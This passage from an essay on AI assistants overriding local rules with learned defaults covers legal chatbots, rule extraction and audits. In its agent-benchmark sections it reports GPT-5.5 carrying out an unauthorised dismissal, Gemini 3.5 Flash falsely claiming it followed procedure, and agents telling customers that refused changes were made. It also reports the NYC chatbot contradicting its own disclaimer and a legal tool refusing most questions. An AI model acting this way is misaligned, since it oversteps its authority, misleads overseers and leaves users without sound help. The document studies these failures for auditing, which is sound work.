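The direct prompt included the altered statute and told the model to treat it as controlling even if it differed from the model's own knowledge. It seems more likely that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had partly memorised the answers to SARA's yes-or-no claims than that they were falling back on rules they had learned. When only the rules changed, GPT-5 still got 77% of the exact tax amounts right, compared with 80% before. A model that kept using the old numbers would have done far worse.

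The answer key may also favour the solver. Kordjamshidi and colleagues produced the new answers by running the edited Prolog rules, and the solver used the same rules. Wherever the edited text and the edited code disagreed, a model that read the text correctly would lose marks. The researchers checked the new rules by hand, but all twelve models, from Llama 3.1 405B to Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 80% and 85% when answering directly under them. Such different models would be less likely to score so similarly if their abilities were the only limit.

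Translating cases for the solver was less accurate than answering directly on claims that required no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. On the original cases, the solver method scored 76 to 81% and direct answers scored 83 to 92%. The model has to state the facts in the exact terms that the rules expect. In a "son" fact, for instance, it must put the child and the parent in the right places, and a program with the two reversed may run without an error. For deposits, the solver will correctly count 14 days from whatever date the model gives it, even if the model gives the day the lease ended when it should give the day the tenant left, a week earlier.

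### When the checker shares the mistake

If the extraction step wrongly writes 30 days, the checker accepts 19 April and rejects the correct answer, 3 April. A correction step could then replace a right answer with a wrong one. Because every part of the system gives consistent results, the final answer may look more trustworthy than a single unverified one.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports errors of this quiet kind in rule code written by a January 2024 model. When the model invented a function, the program crashed, which made the fault obvious. Other programs ran and looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. Newer models do better on short rules. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes five runs in which a model turned one policy sentence into a rule that passed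 all six hidden tests after at most one repair.

Some faults are visible in the structure of the code. If a program applies the usual 30-day limit to every tenancy before it reaches the town's exception, the exception can never take effect. *Hybrid AI Patterns* found that automatic checks caught every structural fault the researchers had planted, while models reviewing sets of 64 rules found an unreachable rule in only two or three cases out of ten. But an automatic check of structure can't detect that a limit of 30 days should be 14.

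That takes evidence from outside the system. Bae argues that testers should compare legal programs with records of real decisions, because a program can score well just by using the same reading of the law as the tester. The two possible readings of the Korean transitional rule give different results for 189 of the yearly company disclosures. The companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. A town could similarly test its deposit program on disputes its housing office has already settled, though officials make mistakes too.

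Open terms cannot be handled this way. An ordinance may let the landlord deduct for damage beyond "reasonable" wear, and no program can settle whether a faded carpet qualifies. Bae gives an example from Germany, where hospitals need a minimum volume of certain procedures and insurers' decisions depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". As the application of that standard changed, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34% to 64%. Ordinary terms can cause problems too. In a study Bae cites, legally trained people coded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on what its key terms meant.

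It makes sense to put the deadline into code and leave the carpet to someone's judgement. Qi and colleagues do roughly this by marking the rules that a program can check, although they rely on the model to identify those rules.

### How the usual rule can return during extraction

The model that writes out the local rule has the same training as the model that answers the tenant, so it could write 30 instead of 14, drop an unusual condition, or add a common one that the local rule doesn't have. Qi and colleagues evidently anticipated this, because their extraction prompt tells the model to copy rules exactly "even when contradicting your training". They didn't test that instruction separately, so its effect is unknown.

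One of their examples looks like a case of this. A document required an assistant at a cloud-computing company to continue its diagnostic routine during an outage, even if a user asked it to switch to chat. Ctx2Skill, a rival method that distils documents into written skills, had recorded a general principle of deferring to the user, and the model using those skills broke the company's rule. But the model also gave way to the user with a plain prompt, so the distilled skill may not have caused the mistake.

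Zhong and colleagues' contracts contradicted only 0.49% of about 24,600 requirements in the grading lists, which gives a rough idea of how often extraction directly contradicts a document. Most of those requirements don't conflict with a familiar rule, though, so the rate could be much higher for local exceptions.

A correct number in an extracted rule may have come from the model's memory instead of the law it was given. In Bae's experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules without the law in its prompt and still gave the right revenue ceiling 60% of the time. A system that relies on memory could fail when the law changes.

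Requiring a quotation for every part of the rule is an easy safeguard. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the ordinance and contains the number used in the rule. This would catch a 30 written in place of a 14, but it would miss a dropped condition or a 10-day limit taken from the clause on itemised deductions.

Comparing extractions by different models would catch some of those errors. Bae mentions a method that uses a solver to find the inputs on which models' versions of a legal rule give different results. If one version gives 3 April and another 13 April for the same tenant, someone should read the ordinance. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, which this comparison would miss.

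A more direct test is to run the extraction on altered copies of the ordinance, such as the one with the invented 23-day limit, and on a copy with an unusual condition, such as requiring the forwarding address to be sent by registered post. The extracted rule should change to match each copy. If the 23-day copy still produces a 30-day rule, the assistant substituted the usual rule during extraction, before it was asked any questions. If the registered-post condition is missing, the clerk knows which part of the real ordinance to compare by hand.

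## What faithful rule-following requires of a deployed assistant

Suppose the town's housing assistant answers 1,000 questions, 50 of which depend on a local exception such as the 14-day deposit limit. It gets 98% of the other 950 right and 60% of the 50. This means 20 of the 50 people who needed the local rule get a wrong answer, but the overall accuracy is still 96.1% (931 + 30 = 961 correct answers), which would look excellent in a report to the town council.

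Overall accuracy can improve while accuracy on the exceptions gets worse. If a newer model raises accuracy on ordinary questions to 99% and lowers it on exceptions to 50%, overall accuracy rises to about 96.6%. A town that compared models by overall accuracy would switch to the newer one, and five more people in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer about the local rule.

Checking a random sample of answers doesn't help much, because 100 random questions would include only about five exceptions. Auditors have to look for the exceptions deliberately.

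### What an audit needs

The town first needs a list of the places where its rules differ from the usual ones. An easy way to start is to ask the assistant's model every likely question without giving it any documents, and have the clerk mark each answer that conflicts with the town's rules. This finds the differences that matter for that model, so the town should repeat the exercise whenever the vendor changes the model. The clerk should also go through the ordinances section by section, since the model will get some local rules right by luck.

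Experts leave gaps in such inventories too. US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months on each annual survey of state unemployment law. Afane and colleagues checked 181 cases where their legal research tool, STARA, reported a provision that the survey didn't list. STARA was right in 135 of them.

Each entry in the inventory needs a pair of questions with the same facts, one where the exception applies and one where the norm does. For example, a tenant who left on 20 March has a deadline of 3 April in the town, which allows 14 days, and 19 April in a neighbouring town that allows 30. The assistant passes only if it gets both right, because an assistant that said "14 days" to everyone would otherwise get a perfect score on the exceptions. Adding the other versions from the four-version test would help show why the assistant failed a pair.

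The number of questions matters as well. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting $n$ independent answers right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 60 cases with no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 5%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 error-free cases. A single error in 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%.

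Sixty questions are rarely 60 independent cases, though. If the town has 12 exceptions and writes five questions on each, a model that misses one exception may well get all five of its questions wrong. In the worst case, the audit has only 12 independent cases, and a clean result could still occur with an error rate as high as 22%. A small town can partly avoid this problem by testing every exception it has. The remaining uncertainty is then about how the assistant handles new facts and wording, rather than untested rules.

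Auditors should also ask each question several times, because the assistant can give different answers to the same question. An assistant that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will give four tenants in a row the right answer only 66% of the time.

### Two chatbots that contradicted the official rule

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city advertised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that when reporters tested it the following March, it wrongly told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Source of Income Discrimination*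 (2023) lists only two exceptions to landlords' duty to accept vouchers, and according to Quartz, the ban on refusing them dates from 2008.

Two of these errors resemble the general rule. No federal law requires shops to accept cash, and many states let landlords refuse vouchers, so a model answering from its training could easily have made both mistakes. The answer about tips doesn't fit this pattern, because federal law also forbids employers to keep tips.

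Even in the cash and voucher cases, nobody outside the city could tell whether the chatbot had retrieved the local rule and applied the usual one anyway, or had failed to retrieve the local rule. The reporters had the chatbot's answers but no record of the passages it had retrieved. A housing rule might not have been among the business pages.

The chatbot's answers also varied. A tenant attorney asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, and it told him no. When the reporters asked the same question twice, word for word, both replies were very different from the one he got.

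The city responded with a more prominent disclaimer telling visitors not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. City staff later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

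The other well-known case concerns a company's own policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduced fare.

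In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision is useful for understanding who is responsible for a chatbot's error, but it is poor evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The chatbot may simply have had an outdated script.

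### Commercial legal research tools

In spring 2024, Stanford researchers put 202 questions to three legal research tools whose makers advertised retrieval as a way to avoid false answers, and published the results as *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on a third. The researchers chose hard questions, so these rates don't describe everyday use, and all three products are now old.

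Because the tools list the documents they fetch, the researchers could suggest a cause for each failure. The last three columns show how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations, and one answer can have several causes.

| Tool | Accurate answers | Poor search | Source that doesn't apply | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
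| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

The researchers name prior override as a risk but didn't test for it. Two of their examples resemble it. In one, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers three southern states. The article it cited described the federal ban but also reported that the court for that region had struck it down. (The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024.) In the other, the same tool described a standard for abortion cases as current law, though it cited three articles that discussed the end of that standard, one of them with "Overturning of Roe" in its title.

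Both answers gave the wider or older rule while citing a text that contained the exception, as would happen if the model's prior overrode the text. But the gun article stated the general rule just before the exception, so the tool could have taken its answer from the first sentence and missed the second. The tools also don't show which parts of a document reach the model. To find out which happened, a tester would have to see the exact input and ask the model what the article said about the Fifth Circuit.

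Later products did better on different questions. In July 2025, Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested three legal products and ChatGPT on about 200 questions from American law firms. Vals' *VLAIR* (2025) reports accuracy of 78 to 81%, and all four products scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without AI. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower.

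Vals told each product which jurisdiction to search, which removes one of the most common sources of error on local questions. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well products on the market perform.

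The scoring wouldn't suit a town either. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular law, answered from its own knowledge anyway, and earned partial credit. Such an answer may help a lawyer starting a search, but a housing assistant that did the same could give a tenant the usual 30 days instead of the period set by the local rule.

The newest of these studies, by Afane and colleagues, goes furthest in separating search failures from misreadings. Most of the provisions STARA missed seem to have been lost in the search, because a keyword filter had removed laws with unusual wording. Of its 46 confirmed false reports, 44 came from misreading a provision and two cited the wrong state's law. Some of the misreadings involved expired rules still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The researchers didn't ask the models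 the same questions without documents, so they couldn't tell how many misreadings came from a learned rule.

The researchers also found that Lexis+ AI changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions depending on whether they asked about three states at a time or all fifty. It was right 83% of the time with three states and 66% with fifty. A town should therefore test its assistant the way tenants will use it.

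### Agents that work under a company's policy

Many firms now give a model a written policy and let it act on email, calendars and customer accounts. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test. Experts adapted ten company handbooks from real policies, then changed the rules that decide each of the 65 tasks, such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid. An agent that follows usual practice will therefore sometimes break the handbook's rules. Programs check whether the agent did everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids.

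In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check in 36.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.3% on Surge AI's later leaderboard, apparently on the same test, so agents are improving quickly. Many unsuccessful attempts failed only one check. When the researchers allowed one failed check, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to about 46%. However, the failed check was often an important one, such as a required approval.

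In one task, the handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for authorisation from the two people, found none, and went ahead anyway. This resembles the atomic chess games in which a model refuted a move and then played it.

This could be a prior override, since a vice-president's order would presumably be enough at many companies. But an agent that obeys whichever message is most urgent would also comply. The researchers could tell these explanations apart by rerunning the task with the same order from someone who would have no authority to dismiss staff at an ordinary company. If the agent still obeyed, usual practice wouldn't explain it.

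Another failure clearly wasn't an override. A pharmacy's handbook required lab results from the past six months, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the lab file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure.

Panavas and colleagues conclude that models treat a handbook as one more source whose influence fades as the work goes on. That fits their examples, but they don't report how often each kind of failure occurred or how many wrong actions matched the original, unaltered rule. With the second count, their benchmark would be much more informative about prior override.

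The 15 healthcare tasks in the benchmark concern billing and insurance, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would follow a hospital's treatment protocol. A hospital would need its own audit, which should include any unusually low or high limits, because GPT-4o rejected documented drug doses that were far from those it had learned.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the right documents from applying them. It gave agents 97 customer requests at an invented bank and about 700 documents on the bank's products and procedures. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks when it had to search for the documents. When the input already contained the necessary documents, the best result, from a different model, was still only 39.7%.

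Those failures may be ordinary mistakes rather than overrides, since a task required 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions on average. The bank's products are also invented, so models have no learned rule for many of them. In one task, though, the bank's policy conflicts with usual practice. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, which most banks would do, but the policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it.

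These scores are from March 2026 and are probably out of date. Sierra, the company that released the benchmark, has since said that the leading results have shifted. At release, Sierra contrasted these scores with those on the older airline, retail and telecom tests, where leading models routinely passed more than 80% of tasks. All the tasks in each older test share a policy of only a few pages, so a vendor's high score on one of them is weak evidence that its assistant can follow a long rulebook.

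### What users need from the assistant

An assistant should quote the rule that governs the answer, with its section number and date. If it writes "30 days" beside a sentence that allows 14, a tenant can see the mistake. Quoting the rule doesn't make the mistake less likely, though. Ask Practical Law AI cited articles that contradicted its answers, and agents in the handbook tests cited the sections they had broken. A program should copy the sentence from the ordinance so that the model can't alter it.

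An assistant's own account of what it did is even less reliable, so an audit should check the records themselves. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the most common violation was a false statement about an action or a record, which occurred in 290 runs. Typically, the system refused a change and the model then told a customer or colleague that it had made the change.

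It also helps to say when the local rule is unusual. The landlord may have read "30 days" in a national guide, and a tenant who knows only the 14-day rule may think she is wrong. The answer could read "14 days in this town, although most places allow 30." The local rule comes first because models were less likely to follow a text after they had given their own answer. The clerk can write these sentences when compiling the inventory, which also keeps the model from inventing differences between the local and usual rules.

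Asking for the town takes the tenant a few seconds. The assistant doesn't need to ask when the answer is the same everywhere, and an operator can use the inventory to decide which questions depend on location.

Some questions should go to a person, such as those where the ordinance has no clear date, two rules conflict, or the answer depends on a word like "reasonable". In the opening example, sending all 50 exception questions to the housing office would give staff only 5% of the total and would prevent all 20 wrong answers, if staff answered correctly. That would be sensible until the assistant passes its audit, if the system can recognise those questions. However, referring too many questions would make the assistant less useful. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer, or answered without sources, more than 60% of the Stanford questions, which makes a tool hard to rely on.

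If the assistant can take actions as well as answer questions, the operator should put firm limits outside the model. Panavas and colleagues recommend programs that block forbidden actions regardless of the model's output. A second model can also check each action against the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that with this check, the share of airline tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points.

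The organisation that runs an assistant should expect to answer for the assistant's errors. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada referred to such terms without producing them. A town or firm would still be unwise to rely on a disclaimer, especially if its assistant tells people they can trust it.

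To correct an error, the organisation also has to know what caused it. For each answer, it should keep the question, the exact passages given to the model, the model version and the reply. If a tenant complains that she was told 30 days, the clerk can then check whether the ordinance was in the input. If it was, the clerk can replace its limit with an invented one and run the input again to see whether the answer changes.
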